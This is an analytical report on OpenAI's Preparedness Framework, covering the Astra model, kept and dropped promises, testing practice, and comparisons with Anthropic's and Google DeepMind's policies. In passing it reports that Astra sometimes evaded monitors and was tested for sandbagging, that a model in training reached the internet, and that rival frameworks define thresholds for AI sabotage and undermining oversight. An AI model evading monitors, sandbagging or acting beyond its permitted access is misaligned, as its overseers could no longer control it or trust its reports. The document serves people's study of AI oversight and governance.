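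OpenAI may have specified part of the Critical standard by 18 August, when it said it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements and was applying the strictest ones to Astra. If these requirements were the Critical standard for security, a halt that began on 7 August could have ended within 11 days. OpenAI published its goals for preventing misuse and misaligned actions on 1 September, after it had restarted the large run and on the same day it declared the safeguards sufficient.

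Version 2 doesn't require OpenAI to publish the standard, so a fuller internal version may have existed earlier. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, or whether staff wrote the standard before they saw how Astra's safeguards performed. The order matters because staff who had already seen the results could choose a standard that the safeguards met.

#### Did it update the framework first?

OpenAI released Astra without first writing a standard for Critical models, although it had said only that it expected to write one. It had some excuse, because the release came only 27 days after its first warning about Astra, and a framework written in that time would probably have been poor. But it had known for much longer that its cyber models were improving quickly. It rated the first one High in February and could have started writing a Critical standard then.

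OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber two months after Astra, still under version 2 of the framework. The only published guidance on what safeguards might be sufficient for either model came from the general goals in *Path to Astra* and an appendix that OpenAI had written for models at the High level.

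## Did OpenAI do and publish what the framework promised?

In both versions of the framework, OpenAI also promised how it would test its models, check the results and report them. Much of this work happens in private, so outsiders have to judge it from what the company publishes and what employees reveal. Since 2025 OpenAI has generally published test results when launching a major model. For several of the 2023 promises, there is no public evidence of whether OpenAI kept them. It dropped or narrowed nearly all of these in April 2025 and was open about only some of the changes.

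In the table, "unknown" means there is no public evidence either way. A monthly report to the board, for example, would normally stay inside the company, so it may exist even though it isn't public. "Dropped" means that OpenAI left the promise out of version 2, whether or not the company had kept it until then.

| Year | Promise | Public evidence | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Keep a frequently updated scorecard | Ratings in system cards from August 2024, but no public updates between launches | Partly kept, then replaced |
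| 2023 | Send a monthly report to the SAG, the leadership and the board | None | Unknown, then dropped |
| 2023 | Test again whenever effective compute more than doubles | None | Unknown, then dropped |
| 2023 | Test versions fine-tuned for misuse | A few tests on older models | Partly kept, then narrowed |
| 2023 | Have independent auditors check the scorecard tests | Tests by outsiders, but no published audit | Unknown, then made optional |
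| 2023 | Hold safety drills, at a recommended minimum of one a year | None | Unknown, then dropped |
| 2025 | Publish results for major deployments | System cards at launch for ChatGPT agent, GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra and others | Kept |
| 2025 | Review the framework at least once a year | A rewrite announced after 16 months | Unknown |
| 2025 | Share findings on the Research Categories where feasible | Results on sandbagging and monitoring for Astra | Partly kept |
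| 2025 | Periodically summarise security audits in public | No audit results in OpenAI's August 2026 account of its security controls | Unknown |

### The scorecard

OpenAI described the scorecard in the Beta as "dynamic (i.e., frequently updated)". It didn't explicitly promise to publish every update, but it presented the scorecard as one of the three sections of a "living document" and said it would indicate its current assessments there, so readers could reasonably expect to find them in the document. The Beta only ever contained the imaginary example. OpenAI published real ratings in system cards, starting with the one for GPT-4o in August 2024, almost eight months after the Beta.

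A system card describes a model at launch, whereas OpenAI was supposed to update the scorecard as staff learned more, including from misuse they observed. If someone had found a much better way of prompting o1 a month after its release, an updated scorecard might have shown a higher risk level, but the system card would have stayed the same. OpenAI may have kept an updated scorecard internally. In April 2025 it replaced the scorecard with Capabilities Reports.

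### What version 2 left out

Safety drills are the clearest case of a promise that OpenAI openly dropped. In the Beta, OpenAI wrote that drills would build "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies and test how staff responded under the pressures of the company's business and culture. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) was supposed to call for them. The Beta was in force for almost 16 months, so at least one drill was due, but there is no public record of any. In the change log for version 2, OpenAI wrote that it was "deprioritizing" drills in favour of continuously attacking and assessing its safeguards. The rest of the document doesn't mention them.

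Attacking safeguards is probably a better way than a drill to find a jailbreak, but it doesn't test whether staff recognise an emergency, know whom to call and are willing to stop valuable work. In June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff saw no need to stop a test that had produced suspicious activity. A drill would have given them practice in making such decisions, though it might not have changed that one.

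The change log doesn't mention three other removals: the rule on computing power, the monthly reports and the audits.

The rule on computing power required new tests whenever a model's effective compute more than doubled. Effective compute combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently the training method uses it. If a new model took 16 times the effective compute of its predecessor, the rule implied about four rounds of tests, one for each doubling. OpenAI has published test results from several points in some models' development, but nothing that shows whether it followed this schedule.

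There was a reasonable case for changing the rule, because a trigger based on compute might have missed gains from better reasoning techniques. The Beta partly addressed this by also requiring tests after a major algorithmic breakthrough, but version 2 has no fixed trigger during training.

The monthly reports are harder to assess because OpenAI never promised to publish them. The Beta also let the SAG's chair, the leadership or the board change how often the reports were made, so a switch to quarterly reports wouldn't have broken the rule. In September 2024, OpenAI promised regular reports to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which suggests that directors were getting some information but doesn't show how often.

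The Beta called for independent auditors to check that OpenAI reported its scorecard results accurately, either by repeating the tests or by reviewing the methods. The SAG would decide how often they did this. Outsiders such as SecureBio and the UK AI Security Institute have since tested OpenAI's models, but that is not the same as checking the company's own figures. METR's narrow review of the gpt-oss experiments came closer to an audit because it examined OpenAI's methods, but it took place after version 2 had replaced the Beta.

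OpenAI seems to have doubted from the start that it could always find auditors. In both of the Beta's example scenarios, an outside audit confirms the results, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found". In version 2, OpenAI promises outside evaluation only if it is "available and feasible" and OpenAI decides that a model needs deeper testing. Mowshowitz objected that the company could decide not to ask, or give outsiders very little time and disregard what they found.

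OpenAI also left out the Beta's commitment to a dedicated Preparedness team. In April 2025, a spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, that the company had already spread preparedness work across several teams. The Financial Times reported more than a year later that OpenAI had disbanded the team, so the July 2026 reorganisation may have completed a gradual change.

### Tests on fine-tuned models

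In the Beta, OpenAI promised to test models fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse, which goes further than removing their refusals. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, thought this was the strongest approach to testing that any AI company had committed to. But in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, he wrote that public reports didn't make clear that OpenAI was doing this. A commenter who had worked on early dangerous-capability tests recalled that in 2022 everyone had expected fine-tuning to become part of them. Nearly three years later, it still wasn't the norm in the industry.

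The Decoder, summarising a Financial Times report, wrote that OpenAI had tested fine-tuned versions of only its older, less capable models. In the o3-mini system card, OpenAI mentioned a biological task that GPT-4o could solve after fine-tuning, but gave no similar result for newer models. This is evidence that OpenAI did some of the promised work, and fairly good evidence that it didn't do all of it.

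Version 2 gives fine-tuning as an example of what testers should do "if the weights will be released". The change log describes the new section as providing "more detail" on elicitation and doesn't mention that the earlier promise covered every model. According to Goldman and Kahn, Adler wrote on X that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was "overall happy" to see the framework updated. They summarised his criticism as OpenAI no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. That is slightly too broad, because version 2 still calls for such tests before a release of weights, and letting customers fine-tune an existing model can require a new assessment.

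OpenAI argues in version 2 that tests should match the access it expects attackers to have. Someone who can only type questions into ChatGPT can't fine-tune the model, so testing a fine-tuned version would exaggerate what that person could do. But someone who stole the weights could fine-tune the model, and the damage could be as great as if OpenAI had published them. Testing fine-tuned models also gives early warning, because a weak model with special training may show what the next model will do without it.

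OpenAI has kept the narrower promise at least once, with gpt-oss-120b. Retraining barely improved that model's hacking ability, so skipping this step may sometimes make little difference. But one experiment can't show how much skipping it would matter for a system like Astra.

### Less time for testing

GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was the first model for which OpenAI reported results under the framework. Some members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the new tests to meet a deadline OpenAI's leaders had set, three people told the Washington Post, in a story carried by the Sun Journal. Before the testing began, OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* reported that the company did the tests in a single week and that a member of the Preparedness team called the timing "squeezed". Windows Central reported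 that an OpenAI spokesman acknowledged the launch had been stressful for the safety team but said the company hadn't cut corners.

Haste probably didn't lead to the wrong decision here, since GPT-4o was far from High in most areas. The party is weak evidence too, since companies plan launches before they finish testing and can cancel them. But if leaders fix the date first, staff who find a problem have to argue for a delay, and that could matter much more with a model close to a threshold.

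In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside testers only days to assess its models. The story drew on eight people familiar with the matter, according to a summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that they sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," one tester said.

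City AM also reported that some researchers thought OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as biological weapons. That view is hard to reconcile with the deep research system card, published less than two months earlier, which included several biology tests. The researchers may have meant the more expensive testing that The Decoder described, which used specially prepared data, fine-tuning and outside experts.

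OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Its spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that "our safety practices continue to be really rigorous" and suggested it was unfair to describe the testing as reduced. When asked about the Financial Times report, the spokesperson referred Obsolete to version 2 of the framework, which OpenAI had just published.

Automation can explain much of the difference. A computer can run thousands of multiple-choice questions in an afternoon, and a company that improves its models every few weeks can't spend six months testing each one. But other evidence takes longer to collect. Seven biology experts spent a week with o3-mini before giving their opinions, and the laboratory trial with novices ran from June to August 2025. A few days is long enough for the automated tests in version 2 but not for deep dives like these, unless OpenAI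 starts them earlier on an unfinished version of the model.

Neither version of the framework sets a minimum testing time, so OpenAI broke no explicit rule by testing quickly.

### Late and missing system cards

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it said only that the model didn't score above Medium in any category. It didn't disclose that the Medium rating was for persuasion until it published the system card in August.

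OpenAI's testing of o1, which it released in December 2024, was disputed because the results in the system card came from an earlier version of the model than the one customers received. The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI commonly tested such "checkpoints", saved copies of a model still in development. One former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

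Testing an earlier version of a model can be good practice because it allows more time, and if the model is far below a threshold, a small later improvement won't change the rating. The risk is greater when the model is near a threshold or the company makes larger changes after the test. Outsiders can't easily tell how much a model has changed. For example, the two versions of o3-mini that OpenAI tested on coding used different tools, so their scores don't show what difference the extra training made. In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI says its tests should approximate what an attacker could get from the "deployment candidate", which appears to allow testing a model similar to the final one.

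OpenAI released deep research in early February 2025 and published its system card about three weeks later. Obsolete noted that OpenAI called deep research a frontier model in the card. People used the product for weeks before they could read about its Medium rating for cybersecurity or OpenAI's warning about novices and biological weapons. OpenAI may still have finished its tests before the launch.

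In its April 2025 announcement of version 2, OpenAI promised to "continue to publish our Preparedness findings with each frontier model release", and cited past examples including GPT-4o and deep research. It had published findings for both models, but not when it released them.

OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1. It released the model on 14 April 2025, the day before version 2 of the framework, and promoted it as a large improvement on GPT-4o in coding and following instructions. The company told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so wouldn't get a separate card. According to Obsolete, OpenAI had committed at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publishing safety results for frontier models, so the commitment covered GPT-4.1 only if it counted as one.

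OpenAI's decision not to publish a system card for GPT-4.1 is defensible if the model was clearly less capable than models OpenAI had already tested. By the time GPT-4.1 was released, OpenAI had published results for o1, o3-mini and deep research. But it had also published a card for GPT-4o, and GPT-4.1 was better than GPT-4o at coding, the ability that led to o3-mini's Medium rating for autonomy. A short notice with GPT-4.1's main scores would have let readers check whether it was less capable than the tested models.

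Version 2 gives o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models but doesn't define the term. It also doesn't define the "major deployments" for which OpenAI must publish results. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that AI companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful new models. She also said that some companies published reports months late or not at all, and that voluntary commitments "only go so far".

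OpenAI's record on timing improved after that. It published system cards when it launched ChatGPT agent, GPT-5, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra, and a model card with gpt-oss. The best-known complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was about which safeguards OpenAI had applied inside the company, not the card's timing.

Later gaps have been in the content of what OpenAI published. OpenAI didn't share the biology thresholds that METR had asked about, and when it designated Astra as Critical, it gave no results from the tests it had promised to run with government agencies. It also plotted some of Astra's self-improvement scores without explaining how they affected the rating.

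### What OpenAI publishes now

System cards have become more useful in one important way since 2024, because OpenAI now reports how well its safeguards work. The early cards concentrated on what models could do, while those for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 also include the results of attacks on the safeguards. OpenAI even disclosed a GPT-5 jailbreak that it was still fixing, which a company that wanted only good publicity would have left out.

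OpenAI has also begun to report on models before release, which version 2 doesn't require because its duty to publish results applies only to deployments. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical, and later that month it disclosed that it had paused some training. In September, it gave accounts of how a model in training reached the internet.

In other respects, OpenAI now publishes less than before. It no longer reports risk levels for persuasion or gives models ratings below High. Readers must infer whether a new model is close to High for self-improvement from a changing set of tests, usually without the pass marks.

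OpenAI has partly kept its promise to share findings on the Research Categories. It published the sandbagging experiments on Astra and acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. These results are important and unfavourable. But OpenAI promised only summaries "where feasible", so it's difficult to say how much would be enough.

### What stays inside the company

OpenAI doesn't publish its full Capabilities Reports or Safeguards Reports. The public gets summaries in the system cards, which usually leave out:

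- the result each safeguard had to achieve, and whether staff set it before testing
- the SAG's estimate of the risk that remains
- the SAG's recommendation, the reasons for it and any disagreement among its members
- whether the chief executive followed the recommendation.

OpenAI has a good reason to keep some of this secret, since a full Safeguards Report could help attackers get around the protections. But this doesn't explain why OpenAI leaves out the SAG's recommendation. Publishing that the group had recommended release, and that the chief executive had agreed, wouldn't help anyone attack the model.

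OpenAI has told journalists a little more about the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) than it has published in the framework. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, had been leading the SAG for about two months. The spokesperson said she was "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including decisions about which protections a model needed. The chair is supposed to rotate, so someone else may lead the group now.

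Outsiders also can't tell whether OpenAI carried out its yearly review. In version 2, OpenAI promised to "review and potentially update" the framework at least once a year, which made the first review due by 15 April 2026. Axios reported in August 2026, 16 months after version 2, that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI attributed the rewrite to its models' progress and its wider safety work, not to the annual review. OpenAI didn't promise to announce the review, so it may have done one on time and kept the text without saying so.

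Employees are better placed than outsiders to notice a broken promise. Under version 2, any employee can raise a concern about a possible violation. OpenAI promises to investigate and to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if it finds one, but it doesn't promise to publish the outcome. Employees also need to know what the company has committed to, and one former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures had been "very siloed", adding: "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it".

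## How does it differ from Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, dates from 17 April. Of the three companies, only OpenAI says it will halt development at a set level of capability whatever its rivals are doing. Anthropic promises more outside review and more regular publication than OpenAI, and Google DeepMind tracks manipulation, which OpenAI no longer does.

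| | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | CBRN threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
| Levels | High and Critical in each area | Separate thresholds, with no common scale | Critical Capability Levels, plus lower Tracked Capability Levels in some areas |
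| Highest level | Halt development until it has specified Critical safeguards | Aim for a strong argument that catastrophe is unlikely | Bring risk to an acceptable level before release or high-risk internal use |
| Pledge to pause | Yes, until it has specified the safeguards | Only in two competitive situations | None |
| Effect of a rival's conduct | May lower safeguards, on three conditions | May trigger a delay, better safeguards or a vote by the board | One factor in judging risk |
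| Misalignment | Safeguards clearly required only with a High or Critical cyber rating | Its own threshold | Its own Tracked Capability Level |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designee, advised by the SAG | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| Outside review | If OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible | Compulsory in some cases | Where appropriate |
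| Publication | Test results and safeguards for major deployments | A Risk Report every three to six months | No general promise |

### What the companies track

Surprisingly, Anthropic's table of thresholds doesn't include cybersecurity, so Astra's ability to break into well-protected systems, which OpenAI rated Critical, would not cross any of Anthropic's thresholds by itself. Anthropic could still cover cyberattacks in its Risk Reports, because it treats the dangers in the table as a minimum. Google DeepMind has only one cyber level.

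Google DeepMind's manipulation level, which it calls exploratory, applies to a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, reasonably resulting in severe harm. The company accepts that this kind of harm develops slowly and that society can defend itself, which is probably close to OpenAI's reason for dropping persuasion. But Google DeepMind kept the category and used this point only to argue against very expensive security. Anthropic has no threshold for manipulation either, but OpenAI is unusual in having tracked persuasion and then stopped.

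OpenAI is the only one of the three to put numbers on the harm it is trying to prevent, such as thousands of deaths. Anthropic defines catastrophic risk by examples, including threats to humanity's existence and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which seems a higher bar. Google DeepMind refers to "severe" harm without giving a figure.

### How the levels compare

Despite its name, Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Level for biology is closer to OpenAI's High level than to OpenAI's Critical level. In April 2026, Google DeepMind also added a lower tier, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. OpenAI had removed its own lower tier a year earlier.

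Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its Critical Capability Levels, to catch a model that might cross one of those levels before its next full assessment. Stein-Perlman had wanted a similar buffer in OpenAI's framework. Google DeepMind doesn't publish the size of its buffer. Anthropic once specified a sixfold buffer, but removed it in October 2024 because the science of testing couldn't support a precise figure.

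Anthropic has stopped listing the controls that future models will need because it found such lists too rigid. It wants developers to make a "strong argument" that their systems are safe, but admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument. OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize" is also open to different interpretations.

The thresholds for AI research differ more. OpenAI's lagging indicator for Critical is several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, whether observed or expected, and Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation caused much of the increase. If computing power and better algorithms together normally made training nine times more effective each year, a doubled rate would make it 9 × 9 = 81 times more effective in a year.

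Anthropic's definition also has a gap, which the company made explicit in July 2026. If progress would have slowed without AI, and AI only kept it at its old speed, the threshold would not be met, however much of the work AI was doing. Anthropic could still reach the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Google DeepMind's highest level similarly applies when AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost.

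### One model under three frameworks

Model M, the invented model from the earlier examples, can help a novice make a known biological weapon.

OpenAI rates M as High, so the company needs strong security while it develops M, and it needs safeguards against misuse before it gives outsiders access.

At Anthropic, M probably crosses the threshold for "non-novel" weapons, which covers significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree. But the wording refers to help with both making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it, so if M could teach laboratory work but couldn't help spread a pathogen, it might be High at OpenAI and below Anthropic's threshold.

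Anthropic names the protections that M would need:

- classifiers at least as robust as the ones it first introduced for this purpose
- controlled exemptions for trusted users
- continual attempts to find jailbreaks, including rewards for outsiders who report them
- security controls against theft.

Anthropic says it will maintain or improve these measures whatever other companies do. It expects, but doesn't guarantee, that a new model will not make its users significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. If the model is significantly more capable than those whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, the company must publish an analysis when it releases the model. Otherwise, it would cover the model in its next Risk Report.

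To reach Google DeepMind's biology level, M must help people with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Suppose M raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills 5,000 people from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The attack would be severe, but expected deaths would rise only from 0.5 to 5 a year. Google DeepMind doesn't explain whether the attack or the increase in expected deaths has to be severe. If M fell short, it might still reach the lower Tracked Capability Level.

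If M reached the Critical Capability Level, Google DeepMind would have to write a safety case and have its governance function accept the remaining risk before a general release. It recommends a level of security for M, based on a scale from the research organisation RAND, that is meant to stop insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. OpenAI's rules are less specific about whom its security must stop. Google DeepMind can accept weaker security, though, if it matches what other companies give similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. OpenAI has no such exception for open weights.

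None of the three frameworks requires protections against misuse before the company's own staff use a model. Google DeepMind states this explicitly in a rule that also exempts further development.

If a rival then published a similar model with no protections, Anthropic's plan for M would stay the same. OpenAI could lower M's safeguards if it met its own three conditions, or could consider the rival's model when judging whether the existing safeguards were sufficient. Google DeepMind could conclude that releasing M adds little risk, and its framework wouldn't require it to announce that the rival had influenced the decision. For M, Anthropic's text is therefore the firmest and Google DeepMind's the most flexible.

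### Pausing, and what rivals change

Anthropic used to promise more. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

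Anthropic replaced this commitment in February 2026. It argues that total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic's framework still commits the company to delaying development and release in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automated research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. In the second, every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can show that it has contained the risk. Anthropic must then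 match or exceed their protections before continuing.

If Anthropic has such a model and a careless rival is three months behind, neither commitment applies, because Anthropic is not clearly ahead and not every competitor is careful. The policy would let Anthropic continue, although the company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. A close race with a careless rival is probably the most dangerous case and the one where the policy requires the least.

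Unlike Anthropic's rule, OpenAI's requires a halt for any Critical model, regardless of the competition. But the halt ends once OpenAI has specified the safeguards, and in August 2026 the company stopped only part of Astra's training, so the two policies may differ less in practice than on paper. Google DeepMind does not promise to stop. For full automation of AI research, it recommends exceptionally strong security but says the whole industry must adopt it.

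OpenAI's marginal-risk clause also looks less unusual beside Anthropic's current rules. If Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high, and relies partly on competitors' risks to justify going ahead, it must explain in its Risk Report:

- how its models and protections compare with its competitors'
- how far the comparison influenced its decision
- what benefits it expects from continuing
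- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If this reasoning plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve. Under OpenAI's clause, the company's leaders make the assessment, though its board can reverse the result. But OpenAI must stay more protective than the careless developer, and Anthropic's rules for this situation contain no such minimum.

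Anthropic has also committed to making a significant effort to match a competitor that introduces a much better protection, if Anthropic could copy it at similar cost. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework has no equivalent commitment.

### Misalignment

Under OpenAI's framework, misalignment matters mainly when a model is already dangerous in some other way, above all in its ability to hack. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both treat misalignment as a danger in itself, but they look for it in different ways.

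Anthropic's threshold depends partly on how people use the model, so a model could cross it as a company gives it more work, without becoming more capable. The threshold applies when staff rely heavily on AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to act alone and deceive, so that sabotage could plausibly make a later catastrophe much more likely. Such a system might, for example, tamper with its successor's training. Anthropic promises to report on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the remaining risk.

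Google DeepMind's threshold depends on what the model can do. It applies when a model understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. Google DeepMind then regularly assesses the risks, including those from high-risk uses by its own staff, and if the risk is unacceptable, it adds protections such as monitoring the model's reasoning.

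Astra's test results would be relevant under either approach. It could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to, and OpenAI's staff use the company's models widely. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, so its framework required protections against misalignment anyway. A model that was equally good at evading monitors but poor at hacking would not clearly have triggered them. OpenAI has since gone beyond the framework's text and now monitors all internal use of its models with tools.

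### Who decides, and who checks

OpenAI describes its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in more detail than either rival describes an equivalent, but the group can't block a release. Anthropic's policy has no such group. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, jointly make the final decision on whether its risk assessment is adequate. On paper, the officer has more power than the SAG, because the job includes approving decisions. Anthropic doesn't explain what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree.

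Google DeepMind describes its governance in a single paragraph that names no officer or committee. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls this part "thin" and notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited outside accountability. But it considers the update an improvement, mainly because of the Tracked Capability Levels and stronger security.

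Anthropic has the strongest outside review requirements of the three companies. When a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information, at least one outsider must review a nearly complete copy. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including any disagreement with what the company removed. The trust can also order a review at other times. For less capable models, Anthropic aims for outside review but doesn't require it. About once a year, Anthropic must also pay an outside organisation to check whether it followed its own procedures.

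OpenAI now allows more outside scrutiny than its framework requires. ITPro reported that OpenAI's four embedded evaluators can use source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, and can question the staff responsible. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI linked the arrangement to its commitments under the White House accord of September 2026. The framework doesn't require any of this, so OpenAI could end it without changing the text.

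Of the three companies, Google DeepMind promises the least public disclosure. It aims to inform governments if a model at a Critical Capability Level poses an "unmitigated and material" risk to public safety, and may share information with others. It must also check each year whether it has followed its framework, but doesn't promise to publish the result.

In October 2024, Anthropic publicly listed four areas in which it had not met the full letter of its policy (Anthropic, 2026). For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests. It judged the resulting risk to be minimal. OpenAI promises to investigate violations of its framework but does not promise to disclose them.

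Anthropic also changes its policy most often, with nine versions published since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Google DeepMind has published four since May 2024, and OpenAI two since December 2023. Frequent revision keeps a policy up to date but also makes it easier for a company to drop a commitment before it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic partly addresses this concern by publishing marked-up copies of its smaller changes, and its board must approve each one.

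### How METR compared them

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The common elements it lists include capability thresholds like OpenAI's.

METR's comparison shows how far OpenAI's basic approach has spread, but it is too out of date to compare the frameworks closely. It covers OpenAI's current version 2, Anthropic's version 2.2 and Google DeepMind's version 3.0, so it predates Anthropic's retreat from its unconditional commitment and Google DeepMind's addition of a lower risk tier.

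## Does the framework bind OpenAI?

OpenAI adopted the Preparedness Framework voluntarily. Its chief executive has the final say on decisions under the framework and changes to it, unless the board steps in. Even so, the company has delayed work and built expensive safeguards because of the framework. Since January 2026, California has also required large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but in May OpenAI chose a different document as its framework under that law.

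### What the chief executive controls

Under version 2, the chief executive appoints the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), decides on releases and is responsible for "resourcing the implementation" of the framework, which includes deciding how much work goes into safeguards. As with releases, the SAG makes a recommendation on changes to the text and the chief executive decides. OpenAI doesn't have to get outside approval or give notice of changes.

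Suppose the safeguards for Model M need three more months of work and a rival is about to launch. Version 2's procedure would allow the chief executive to disagree with the SAG, judge the remaining risk acceptable and release M at once, or to change the rule first and then release M. A release would clearly break the framework only if the chief executive agreed that the safeguards were inadequate and went ahead anyway.

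The board could reverse any of these decisions, so how far the framework binds OpenAI depends a lot on whether the directors would. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman advised readers to assume that OpenAI will do whatever its leadership wants, and didn't expect the SAG, the Safety and Security Committee or the board to object successfully. Kolter later testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay and that the company hadn't resisted, which is some evidence that Stein-Perlman was too pessimistic.

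### The Coggins study

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) makes a more systematic case against the framework. It uses affordance theory, which studies what an object makes possible for the people who use it. In this theory, an object can allow, encourage, discourage, request, demand or refuse an action. "Demand" and "refuse" are the strongest because nobody can work around them.

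The researchers labelled the passages of version 2 that concern the chief executive, the SAG and the board committee. They also compared the dangers OpenAI tracks with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the research literature into 24 categories. They found that the framework:

- requests evaluation of some risks in three of the 24 categories, and demands none
- encourages OpenAI to release models with Medium capabilities
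- allows the chief executive to release more dangerous models, especially if other developers do so.

The paper's point about the chief executive is largely right, since version 2 lets OpenAI's leadership reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice or act without it. The paper's other findings are weaker.

The researchers say the framework demands nothing because it is "nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard, no company's written policy could demand anything, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI's is worse than Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's. They also apply the standard inconsistently, because they say the framework "refuses" to let the SAG block the chief executive, and "refuse" is as strong a label as "demand".

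The 24 categories include unfair discrimination, environmental harm and the welfare of AI systems. OpenAI never meant this framework to cover them, and Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI tests for some other risks, such as bias, outside it. "Encourages" is also too strong a word for Medium models. The framework allowed their release because the Medium level triggered no special rules, which is why OpenAI dropped the level. For more dangerous models, the main finding leaves out the three conditions in the marginal-risk clause, though an endnote quotes them.

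Coggins and colleagues also wrongly stated that Sam Altman, the chief executive, "currently co-leads" the Safety and Security Committee, citing an announcement from May 2024. Altman had left the committee in September 2024, a year before they wrote. This weakens their argument that the committee isn't independent, although most of its members also sat on the company's board.

The researchers acknowledged that they hadn't compared the framework with other companies' policies or systematically studied how it interacts with regulation. Their method tests how much discretion the text leaves OpenAI, but it can't show how OpenAI uses that discretion.

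### What former employees said

Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's Superalignment team before leaving the company, wrote on X on 17 May 2024 that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that his team had struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence. That June, he and other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter arguing that the companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and that employees could raise concerns through an anonymous hotline.

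William Saunders, another signatory, told a US Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024 that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He had resigned that February, so most of what he described happened before the Beta or in its first weeks. The day before he testified, OpenAI had published the results of its own safety and security review.

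Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for artificial general intelligence, wrote in October 2024 that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for it. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. The company thanked him and supported his decision to continue his research elsewhere.

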